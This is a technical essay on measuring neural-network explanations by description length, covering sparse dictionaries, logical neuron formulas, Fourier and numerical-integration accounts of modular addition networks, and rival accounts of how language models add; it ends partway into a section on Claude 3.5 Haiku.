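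They tested their approach on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths to the same reconstruction error and rounded each nonzero number to about five bits. Narrow dictionaries contained dots and small fragments, while very wide ones contained what looked like whole digits from the dataset. The shortest description came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging, but they judged by eye, on one small dataset, that strokes are more meaningful.

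Single directions may also be the wrong primitive for concepts that vary continuously. A curve in an image can have any orientation, for instance, and an ordinary SAE uses separate directions for different ranges of angles. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, grouped directions into blocks and found a single block that covered every orientation. Blocks also take fewer bits to identify. If each block contains four directions, choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes 78 bits, while choosing the same number of directions individually, 40 out of 4,000, takes 319. On the image model DINOv3, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary width and sparsity level tested. The shortest descriptions used blocks of two to four directions.

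### Who pays for the dictionary?

Ayonrinde and colleagues drop the decoder from their comparisons because the sender transmits it only once. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) also leaves it out, because the sender and receiver share it. By contrast, Fel and colleagues divide the length of the dictionary by the number of tokens it encodes and add the result to each token's description length, along with the bits needed to correct errors. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) has one penalty for introducing a direction and another for each use of it.

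The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers, which take 153.6 million bits at 8 bits each. The table shows this total spread over different amounts of text.

| Tokens described | Dictionary bits per token | Total bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 153,600 | 155,005 |
| 38,680 | 3,971 | 5,376 |
| 1 million | 154 | 1,559 |
| 1 billion | 0.15 | 1,405 |

For fewer than about 38,700 tokens, roughly the length of a novella, sending the activations directly gives a shorter description. Over billions of tokens, the dictionary adds almost nothing to the description length per token, but this isn't true of a dictionary with one entry per input, because each new input needs an entry as long as the activations it describes. Counting the dictionary's length therefore rules out lookup tables much more firmly than the log₂ D term does.

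For a network that adds modulo 59, a dictionary of 512 directions in a layer with 128 activations would take 524,288 bits, or 151 bits per input, which is about 26 times the length of the table of outputs. However, the dictionary describes activations rather than outputs, and listing those activations would take about 3.6 million bits.

None of these figures includes a label for any direction. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that a person or another program still has to interpret the features to produce an explanation in words.

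### Logical formulas for single neurons

Another approach starts with concepts that already have labels. A *compositional explanation* describes a neuron in an image network with a logical formula, such as "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior". Finding one requires images in which people have marked where each concept appears. A computer then compares the pixels that satisfy the formula with the pixels where the neuron is highly active. The score, called *intersection over union* (IoU), is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, so a perfect match scores 1.

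Earlier methods built formulas one concept at a time and kept only the five best candidates at each step, so they could miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) calculates the highest score each unfinished formula could still reach and discards those that cannot lead to the best one. This guarantees finding the best formula of up to three concepts. With a list of 1,198 concepts, the older search missed the best formula for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third.

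The score usually improved only slightly, even when the words in the formula changed a lot. For one neuron, replacing "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow" with "(pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool" raised the score only from 0.0435 to 0.0466. When such different formulas score almost the same, the highest-scoring one is weak evidence about what the neuron detects.

A formula's length in bits depends on how many concepts are on the list. With three connectives (AND, OR and AND NOT) and at most three concepts per formula, a list of 25 concepts allows about 126,000 formulas, so specifying one takes 17 bits. A list of 1,198 concepts allows about 15 billion, so specifying one takes 34 bits. These figures exclude the information needed to define the concepts, which people supplied by annotating many thousands of images.

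A 34-bit formula may also explain very little. Suppose a neuron is highly active on 0.5% of pixels, and a formula with a score of 0.1 covers the same number of pixels. If we code each pixel separately, knowing the formula shortens the list of active pixels by only about 8%, so nearly all of the explanation's length would be corrections. Yet 0.1 is a fairly good score in this field. La Rosa and Gilpin treat only neurons below 0.04 as uninterpretable.

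Allowing longer formulas raises the score. A formula with ten concepts from the longer list takes about 116 bits. La Rosa and Gilpin note that the best score would approach 1 with no limit on length, but a formula with thousands of concepts would be little better than a lookup table in words. They use a limit of three because long formulas don't help people understand a neuron.

The formulas also depend on who or what marks the concepts. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) replaced the human markings with markings from a model that can look for any concept a user names. They kept the same list of concepts, but the two sets of formulas shared only 56% of their labels for the neurons' strongest activations. One neuron's label changed from "CD player" to "video player". Another neuron seemed to detect shop windows, which were missing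 from the list, so its formula used "trade name" instead. Adding shop windows to the list raised the score.

An unsuitable concept list can still produce a high score. When La Rosa and Gilpin tested a bird classifier on general scenes, a match with "pool table" scored 0.328, although the classifier's training photographs contained no pool tables. In a survey of 100 people, respondents gave formulas from these scenes an average of 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the classifier's task, compared with 4.30 for formulas from a list made for birds. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) similarly reports that three other methods gave very different explanations of the same model when researchers switched labelled datasets. A formula can therefore be provably optimal for its concept list, images and length limit, and still describe the neuron poorly.

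### Pricing sentences with a language model

Ordinary sentences can express concepts outside any fixed list. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron in a version of GPT-2, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. They scored each description by how closely the predictions followed the real activations. More recently, Gemini wrote eight-word labels for pieces of a network's weights.

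Eight bits per character is too high a price for such sentences, because English is predictable. A language model gives a probability for each token based on the tokens before it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains how a standard coding method turns these probabilities into a text of about this length:

sum over tokens of −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens).

Suppose a model assigns the four words of "fires on French nouns" probabilities of 1/64, 1/2, 1/4,096 and 1/16. The sentence then takes 6 + 1 + 12 + 4 = 23 bits instead of 168. If the model assigns "Faroese" a probability 64 times lower than "French", then "fires on Faroese nouns" takes 29 bits. The extra 6 bits reflect how often people write about Faroese, not whether a network needs more machinery to recognise Faroese nouns.

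The reference language is now the model's expectations about text, which come mostly from what people have written. Familiar topics and familiar ways of writing get short descriptions. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found significantly longer codes for poems than for Wikipedia or ordinary web text. A plainly worded label would therefore probably have a shorter code than a poetic one with the same meaning.

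The reader needs the same model to decode the message. A model with 8 billion weights takes 64 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, about 390,000 times the length of the LambdaLisp interpreter. The invariance theorem's bound grows with the length of the interpreter, so with one this large, the bound is too loose to be useful for a 23-bit sentence.

Even a reader with the model would not know exactly what the neuron does. The sentence doesn't specify how strongly the neuron fires, or whether it fires on "table" in English text, since "table" is a noun in both languages. A complete measure of the explanation's length would also include the bits needed to correct the predictions a reader makes from the sentence. OpenAI's prediction test measures something close to this, but in correlations instead of bits.

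### Which primitives do people use?

If the aim is to make explanations easy for people, experiments could help choose the primitives. Psychologists and philosophers use the term *language of thought* for a hypothetical set of mental primitives and the rules for combining them. *LT2C2* (Romano, Sigman and Figueira, 2013) presents one for strings of 0s and 1s. It has only two kinds of instruction, one to print a digit and one to repeat a program a given number of times. The string 1001001001 has size 10 when written out, but only 3.8 when written as a 1 followed by three repetitions of "001". The language can't do arithmetic, so it can't express the rule behind the binary digits of π, which most people would also miss.

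Romano, Sigman and Figueira asked 38 people with programming experience to press one of two keys at random, 120 times in each of four rounds. They discarded 14 of the 152 sequences as extremely predictable. The rest had an average size of 48.4, compared with 53.0 for sequences from a standard random number generator and 53.9 for sequences from atmospheric noise. The human sequences also became slightly simpler towards the end of a round. A program that predicted the next key by finding the continuation with the shortest description was correct 56% of the time, and 58% after tuning to each person.

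These results show that people produce repetition when they try to be random. They are weaker evidence that people think with a "repeat" instruction, because Romano and colleagues did not compare their language with alternatives. Their language also has no instruction for symmetry, although they cite earlier work in which symmetry helped explain what people see as random. The best settings varied widely between participants, so people may not share a single description language.

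Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman compared rival languages in *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (2016). Participants learned hidden rules about groups of objects from examples, and the researchers tested which set of primitives best predicted how their answers changed as they learned. The best sets had many logical connectives, although a single connective is enough to define all the others. The results also favoured primitives for making statements about all or some of the objects in a group. These findings give some support to using AND, OR and NOT in explanations meant for people, but they aren't evidence that networks use them.

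### Concepts without a name

A network may use concepts that no person has, so its description in words could be long even if the network is highly structured. There are already signs of this. La Rosa and Gilpin found a neuron that got unrelated labels from the two sources of markings, although the images behind both labels shared a visual pattern that the concept list didn't include. Some features in the 6 × 6 Othello network also didn't fit a hand-made list of game concepts.

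One reply is that people can define a new concept once and then reuse it. In the GPT-2 dictionary, a direction takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits to define and about 15 bits to name afterwards. The total is about 6,160 bits if only one explanation uses the direction, but if 100 do, it falls to about 76 bits per explanation, with 61 for a share of the definition and 15 for the name. Similarly, the 7,070-bit definition of "French noun" saves nothing if it is used to explain only one neuron, but it starts to save bits when it is reused for a second, such as one that fires on French nouns at the start of a sentence.

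I think this reply works when the new concept is used often, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people may still fail to find a short definition when a concept is unfamiliar. A list of 768 numbers also lets a computer detect a concept without teaching it to a person. Hu points out that a few examples are usually enough to teach someone what an avocado is, because teacher and learner have similar experiences. For a concept found only in a network, researchers could measure how many examples people need before they can predict when the feature is active.

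## Fourier components and other mathematical functions as primitives

Cosines give the best descriptions so far of small networks that add modulo 59, although people rarely use cosines to add whole numbers. A *Fourier component* is a wave of the form cos(wa + φ), where a is a whole number from 0 to 58 and w = 2πk/59. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which is how many times the wave repeats over the 59 numbers, and φ is the *phase*, which shifts the wave sideways. Frequencies k and 59 − k produce the same waves at whole numbers, so there are 29 distinct nonzero frequencies. Any function of one number from 0 to 58 is the sum of a constant and one wave at each of these frequencies, each with its own height, or *amplitude*.

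### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it does so. The network places each number on several circles, one for each frequency it uses, so that a number becomes an angle, like an hour on a clock face. Its middle layers multiply sines and cosines together, which gives the cosine of the sum of two angles, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Every candidate answer c then gets a score close to

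score(c) = sum over frequencies of α × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where α is the amplitude, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest score. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough to identify the right answer. But at modulus 59 the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.994, so a small error could reverse their order. With frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22 at equal amplitudes, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer 1.89, because a wrong answer that scores high on one frequency usually scores low on another.

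The network at modulus 113 used five of the 56 available frequencies, and the formula explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five made the predictions much worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction loss by 70%.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks at modulus 59. When they held the attention constant, so that the attention layer could no longer multiply its inputs, the scores followed a different formula:

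score(c) = sum over frequencies of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Such a network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies in the direction halfway between them, or exactly opposite, and the next layer doubles its angle to get the sum. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, making the scores weak. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time and found that this "pizza" formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. One circle gave the right answer for 32.8% of inputs and three together for 91.4%, so the circles compensate for each other on inputs where one gives weak scores. Some other networks placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves instead of circles.

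### A layer of neurons as numerical integration

Neither account explains how the neurons carry out their part of the computation. Zhong and colleagues ran the layer on every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, which is the same as making a table of its outputs. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues looked for a shorter account of a pizza network with 512 neurons at modulus 59. Because the attention is constant, each neuron receives the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. It applies ReLU to this sum, and the result raises or lowers each of the 59 scores.

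Yip and colleagues first split each neuron's weights into waves. In most neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variation in the input weights and more than 98% in the output weights. The input and output frequencies almost always matched. The neurons therefore form four groups, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

They then compared phases and found that a neuron that responds to the input a with cos(wa + φ) contributes to the score of the answer c with a weight of cos(wc + 2φ), so its output phase is twice its input phase. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubling at modulus 23.

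The two inputs to a neuron add up to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 × cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ).

The factor with a − b is the same for every neuron in a group. It only scales the group's total, and it is the weak spot in the pizza formula. Without it, the group's contribution to the score of c is

sum over neurons of width × ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ).

This has the same form as an estimate of the area under a curve from a row of rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands and how high it is, and the size of its weights determines the width. If the phases cover the circle densely, the sum approaches an integral with an exact value:

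∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

To check this, let u = w(a + b)/2 + φ. ReLU removes the half of the circle where cos u is negative, which leaves u between −π/2 and π/2. The second cosine becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), which expands to cos 2u cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin 2u sin(w(a + b − c)). The sine term's contributions from positive and negative u cancel. The integral of cos u cos 2u over this range is ⅔, so the clock's cosine, cos(w(a + b − c)), remains.

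### A bound that covers every input at once

A real layer has a finite number of rectangles, so the sum differs from the integral. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so inside a rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these worst cases takes one pass through the neurons. The total doesn't depend on a, b or c, so it holds for all 3,481 inputs without running the network on any of them. Yip and colleagues add an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled. The calculation takes time linear in the number of parameters, so it is a very short proof by Gross and colleagues' standard.

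| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed limit on the error | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Actual error, from trying every sum | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The errors are fractions of the integral's average size, so a limit of 1 would be no better than assuming that the layer outputs zero. All four limits are below 1, but they are more than ten times the actual errors and too loose to guarantee correct answers. Even when a = b and the four amplitudes are equal, errors this large could lower the right answer's score by 1.4 and raise a wrong answer's by as much, which together exceed the right answer's lead of 2.1. Yip and colleagues acknowledge that a bound on the complete scores would need to include terms that theirs omits.

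The analysis was repeated on 151 networks with different random starting points. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. These 100 networks had 358 groups of neurons in total, and in 82% of the groups the actual errors were all below 0.1. Numerical integration therefore describes most of these networks well, but not all.

In the main network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the complete scores and the pizza formula only 86%, which seemed to contradict the pizza account. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second wave in most neurons, with twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza formula is weak. When the researchers kept only the part of the scores that comes from the absolute value in ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the pizza formula explained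 99% of the variation.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the clock and pizza networks, the inputs to a group of neurons formed a filled disc, as the pizza account predicts. They conclude that the clock's geometry, with every pair of numbers on the rim of the circle, doesn't arise naturally in training. A network can still have clock-like scores at its output, so whether it counts as a clock or a pizza depends partly on where researchers measure it.

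### The bit ledger

The wave explanation needs many more parts than the expression `(a+b)%59` because it describes a network, which the expression does not. The ledger adds the parts one at a time and compares the running total with the 20,477-bit table. Each phase, amplitude and character of Python takes 8 bits.

| Item | Bits | Running total | Margin over the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which four of the 29 frequencies | 20 | 20 | 20,457 |
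| Four amplitudes | 32 | 52 | 20,425 |
| The formula that combines the neurons | 672 | 724 | 19,753 |
| 512 phases | 4,096 | 4,820 | 15,657 |
| Which group each neuron belongs to | 1,024 | 5,844 | 14,633 |
| The size of each neuron's weights | 4,096 | 9,940 | 10,537 |
| The second wave in each neuron | 4,416 | 14,356 | 6,121 |
| A definition of the cosine | 904 | 15,260 | 5,217 |

The explanation is shorter than the table at every line. The formula is this Python expression, where `N` lists the neurons and `W` is a wave:

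`max(range(59),key=lambda c:sum(r*max(0,W(k*a,f)+W(k*b,f))*W(k*c,2*f)for k,r,f in N))`

The last line of the ledger addresses the complaint that a language with built-in cosines leaves their definition out of the description length. Whole-number arithmetic can produce all the necessary values from two starting values by repeatedly applying cos((n + 1)θ) = 2 cos θ cos nθ − cos((n − 1)θ). A Python definition that does this takes 113 characters, only about 6% of the total.

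Most of the length comes from the individual neurons. Computing each output phase by doubling the input phase already saves 4,096 bits. In He and colleagues' network, the phases were spread around the circle and the weights had nearly equal sizes. This suggests replacing two of the 4,096-bit lines with an instruction to space the phases evenly and make the weights equal in size. But in Yip and colleagues' network, the gaps between neighbouring phases at frequency 12 average 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what randomly scattered phases would give. The shorter version would therefore describe an idealised network instead of the actual one.

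The margin of 5,217 bits is not very secure. Using 16 bits instead of 8 for each phase and size would bring the explanation to about 27,600 bits, which is longer than the table. Any sums that the simplified neurons get wrong also add to the length. If the neurons were right for only 91.4% of inputs, as the three circles of Zhong and colleagues were, the 299 exceptions would take about 5,280 bits, which is more than the margin.

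However, the table of outputs contains nothing about the neurons. A table for the layer would list each neuron's response to the 59 values of a and its weight for each of the 59 answers. At 8 bits per number, this takes 483,328 bits, or 32 times the length of the explanation. The explanation leaves out the last few per cent of variation in those weights, but it would still be much shorter than the table if each phase took 16 bits instead of 8.

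### The lookup table is an expansion too

A lookup table is also a sum of simple functions. A *spike* is a function that equals 1 at one input and 0 at all others. The table for a function f is f(0) times the spike at 0, plus f(1) times the spike at 1, and so on. A table and a Fourier expansion differ only in the functions they add up, which mathematicians call a *basis*. For a function of one number modulo 59, both bases have 59 members. (The Fourier basis consists of the constant and two components for each of the 29 frequencies.)

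The *uncertainty principle* for finite groups limits how short a function can be in both. Suppose there are N inputs, and a function is nonzero at S of them and has F nonzero Fourier components. Then S × F is at least N. Tao, in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*, gives the standard proof, which has three steps:

1. The largest component, M, is at most the average size of the function over all inputs.
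2. Because the function is zero except at S inputs, this average is at most √(S/N) times the function's root mean square (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality).
3. The root mean square equals the square root of the sum of the squared components (Plancherel's theorem), which is at most √F × M.

Together these give M ≤ √(SF/N) × M, so SF must be at least N.

When the number of inputs is a prime p, Tao's own theorem gives a much stronger bound than the product rule: S + F is at least p + 1. For example, a function modulo 59 that is nonzero at 10 inputs needs at least 50 components by Tao's theorem, but only at least six by the product rule. His proof uses a fact that Chebotarëv first proved in 1926. If a function is zero outside some set of n inputs, its values at those inputs can be recovered from its components at any n frequencies. If S + F were at most p, at least S components would be zero,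 and recovering the function from S of them would make it zero everywhere, which contradicts its being nonzero at S inputs.

This holds only when the modulus is prime. Modulo 60, the function that marks the multiples of 10 is nonzero at six inputs and has only ten nonzero Fourier components. The six multiples form a *subgroup*, a set closed under addition. Modulo 59, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole set, so no function of one number has few nonzero terms in both bases.

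The limit is weaker for the addition table, which has two inputs. Tao reports an extension by Roy Meshulam that covers this case. It implies that a score built from four frequencies, which has eight nonzero components, is nonzero on at least 3,068 of the 3,481 input pairs. But the function that records whether 59 divides a + b is nonzero at only 59 pairs and has only 59 nonzero components, which is 1.7% of either basis.

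The principle also counts terms rather than bits, so it doesn't account for patterns that a loop could express once, like the one in the weights of AND. And it applies to exact functions, while a network only has to give the right answer the highest score. A score of exactly 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones would need 59 components, but the networks use only eight.

### One wrong entry

Suppose a network adds modulo 59 correctly, except that it answers 40 for 3 + 5. Listing this error as an exception to the rule takes about 18 bits. In a language that has only waves, the correction is a spike at one of 3,481 inputs, and a spike has equal components at all 3,481 combinations of frequencies for a and b. At 8 bits each, these components take 27,848 bits, which is more than the whole table takes. Leaving out half of them would halve the correction at 3 + 5 and add small errors at the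 other inputs.

A language for explaining networks should therefore include both waves, which describe a rule briefly, and exceptions, which do the same for isolated mistakes. A single network can also combine the two. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 with random answers for a tenth of the training examples. With a small amount of weight decay (a training penalty on large weights), the network learned nearly all the random answers and also got nearly all unseen sums right. Listing the roughly 1,020 random answers as exceptions would take about 21,000 bits, compared with 87,000 for the full table at this modulus. With five times as much weight decay, the network learned only the rule.

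Nanda and colleagues used the same contrast to detect memorisation during training. They removed the five key frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training examples. Stored answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing five should barely affect a network that has memorised them, but a network that relies on the rule should fail. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the loss without the key frequencies fell along with the ordinary training loss, as expected from memorisation. The loss without the key frequencies then rose until about pass 9,400, although the network still got unseen sums wrong. Accuracy on unseen sums improved suddenly only after that, as weight decay removed the stored answers.

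### Representations, cosets and remainders

These networks can also be described with group representations instead of waves. A *group* is a set with an operation like addition, in which every step can be undone. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices matches the group's operation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposes that networks learn such matrices for a and b, multiply them, and score each candidate answer by a sum of diagonal entries called the *character*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the character of a rotation through an angle θ is 2 cos θ. This gives the clock formula again, so the two vocabularies differ only for other groups. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) uses representations to study training on finite groups in general.

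*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) repeated the earlier experiments and reached a different conclusion. A *coset* is a subgroup shifted by a fixed amount. Modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup, and its other cosets are {1, 4} and {2, 5}. The weights did concentrate on particular representations, but the network did not contain the representation matrices. Its neurons responded to coset membership, and each candidate answer's score was the number of cosets it shared with the right answer. This number correlates with the character, so the earlier experiments had found a real match with representations, but it was misleading about the mechanism. Some functions can be described using either cosets or representations, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies those that are constant on cosets and also combine the entries of a single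 representation.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes modular addition in terms of *approximate cosets*. Exact cosets are little help when the modulus is a prime such as 59, because the only ones are single numbers and the whole set, and a description in terms of single numbers is a lookup table. At frequency 12, adding 5 to a number moves it only 1/59 of a turn around the circle, because 12 × 5 = 60, which is 1 modulo 59. So 49, 54, 0, 5 and 10 are neighbours on that circle, and a neuron that fires for one usually fires for the others. The neuron's activity narrows the answer down to a set of such neighbours, which is an approximate coset, and groups of neurons with other frequencies narrow it down in other ways.

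McCracken and colleagues compare this to the *Chinese remainder theorem*, by which a number modulo 91 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, five random frequencies at modulus 59 have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead by at least a tenth of its score. Most of Yip and colleagues' 151 networks had three to five frequencies.

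For modular addition, switching between these vocabularies barely changes the explanation's length. Specifying a frequency, a rotation or a step between neighbours means making the same choice among 29 options, which takes 4.9 bits. The choice of vocabulary matters more for predicting what networks learn on other tasks. At modulus 66, which is not prime, McCracken and colleagues found that networks prefer frequencies that correspond to exact cosets. The clock formula alone does not predict this preference.

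Square waves are a more serious alternative to cosines. According to *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), simple ReLU networks trained on modular addition learn input weights that roughly switch between a high and a low value. A language that includes square waves can describe one with a single item, but a language of cosines needs a series of frequencies, the strongest of which accounts for only about 81% of the variation. In Yip and colleagues' transformers, one frequency usually explained more than 96%, so cosines are the better primitive there. The best primitive may therefore depend on the type of network, even for the same task.

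The same paper extracted phases from networks that were only 0.40% accurate, because their training data had wrong labels, and used them to build idealised networks that were 95.8% accurate. The phases evidently contain much of the algorithm. But some of the accuracy may come from the clean waves that replaced the original weights, and therefore from the description language rather than the network.

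### Were the waves found or imposed?

A few waves are enough to describe the network's weights, which is evidence that the network uses them. A Fourier expansion alone would not be evidence, because every function has one. If a neuron's weights were random, the strongest of the 29 frequencies would account for about 14% of their variation on average, far below the 96% that Yip and colleagues observed. Nanda and colleagues' removal experiments also show that the scores depend on these frequencies.

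Another control is to describe the same network in a different basis, as *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) did for a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113. An earlier study, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), had found that multiplication networks use all frequencies about equally, which suggested a less regular algorithm than the one for addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so Nguyen replaced each number with its exponent before looking for waves. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so this relabelling turns multiplication modulo 113 into addition modulo 112.

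| Measure | Waves over the numbers | Waves over the exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the input weights (0 = even, 1 = a single frequency) | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with more than 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network looks like noise in one basis and like a clock in the other. This shows that Fourier analysis doesn't find a few strong waves in every trained network, and that a long description in one basis is weak evidence of memorisation. Nguyen's choice of basis came from the structure of multiplication and takes only a few bits to state. If an analyst could choose any order of the 112 numbers, stating that choice would take about 606 bits, and a fair measure of description length would have to include them.

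A similar control for addition would be to scramble the names of the numbers before training. These networks receive each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 7 comes after 6, so scrambling shouldn't affect how well they learn. The waves should then appear only when the numbers are put in the scrambled order. Stating that order for 59 numbers takes about 266 bits, and adding those bits to the explanation in the ledger would still leave it shorter than the table.

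Wang and colleagues derived the Fourier basis from the training data, without assuming that waves matter. They studied the start of training, when the weights are small, and showed that the data then affect the weights mainly through tables of how often each answer occurs with each pair of inputs. For modular addition, these tables are shifts, which move every number along by a fixed amount. Waves keep their shape under every shift, so each frequency grows or shrinks almost independently, and usually one comes to dominate a neuron. In a small test at modulus 7, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency in 93% of them.

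They applied the same method to bitwise XOR on the numbers 0 to 63. It predicted that neurons would specialise in the *Hadamard basis*, another name for the Fourier characters that make parity short to describe. After training, the neurons that had grown largest were concentrated on single members of this basis. The approximation covers only part of training and requires a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU. But they predicted these primitives before there were any trained weights, so nobody could have chosen the primitives to fit the weights.

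## Addition in language models, described as heuristics and as trigonometry

Small networks built for modular addition are trained only on sums, but language models learn to add while learning to predict text. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research groups published accounts of how language models add. One group concluded that the models have no general algorithm, and another that they use the clock algorithm. The third described small lookup tables working alongside rough estimates. The first two groups studied nearly the same models, so their disagreement is a good test of whether the conclusion depends on the vocabulary used to describe the model.

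### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. They used bare prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and all four operations. They found the parts of each model that matter by *activation patching*, which means running the model on one prompt, replacing one part's activations with those from another prompt, and measuring how much the answer changes. In the smaller Llama, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and neurons from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each later layer, 200 neurons (about 1.5%) were enough to produce the answer.

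They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers and identified several kinds of pattern by eye. Some neurons respond when the result lies in a range, such as 150 to 180. Others respond to a remainder, to particular digits, or to two equal numbers. A program then matched neurons to specific rules of these kinds. For a rule that covers k prompts, it found the k prompts that activated the neuron most and counted a match if the two sets overlapped by at least 60%. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons studied for each operation followed at least one rule.

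Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and affected other sums less. In tests on single sums, switching off neurons whose rules applied to the sum did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons with other rules. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use an unordered "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums.

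The 60% standard is loose. For example, the rule "the first number ends in 6" covers 9,030 of the 90,601 possible pairs. Listing the 9,030 pairs that activate a neuron most takes about 42,400 bits. Stating the rule takes only about 12 bits, which specify a three-digit pattern with optional blanks and whether it applies to the first number, the second number or the result. But if the rule gets exactly 60% of the listed pairs right, correcting its errors takes about 30,100 more bits.

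### Numbers on a helix

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) reported that Fourier components, or waves, matter for addition in a version of GPT-2 with extra training on sums. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for these components in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, none of which had such extra training.

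They gave GPT-J every number from 0 to 360 and found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in its early activations. They also found a direction in which the activations grew steadily as the number rose from 0 to 99, so they modelled each number as a point on a *helix*, a curve that circles while moving along a line. Their helix has four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and one shared line. It uses nine functions of a number: the number itself, and a sine and a cosine for each period.

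"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" describes a test of the helix in which GPT-J was given a sum with the wrong first number, and that number's activations were replaced with the helix's values for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when the right number's real activations were used. A polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the result depends on numerical order and not just on the flexibility of the curve.

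According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads copy the helices for a and b to the last position, layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into the answer. They also fitted the inputs of 4,587 neurons as sums of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. Using the fits in place of the real inputs preserved about 75% of performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark took this as strong evidence for the clock algorithm, but they could not find how layers 14 to 18 build the new helix. They suspected the network uses the identity for the cosine of a sum. They also said the clock might be one of several methods, since the helix for a + b had less influence in Llama than in the other models.

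### Last digits and rough sizes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced its neurons with a *cross-layer transcoder*, a dictionary of 30 million features trained to reproduce what the neurons do. They could then draw an *attribution graph* for a single prompt, showing how the active features influence each other and the model's answer.

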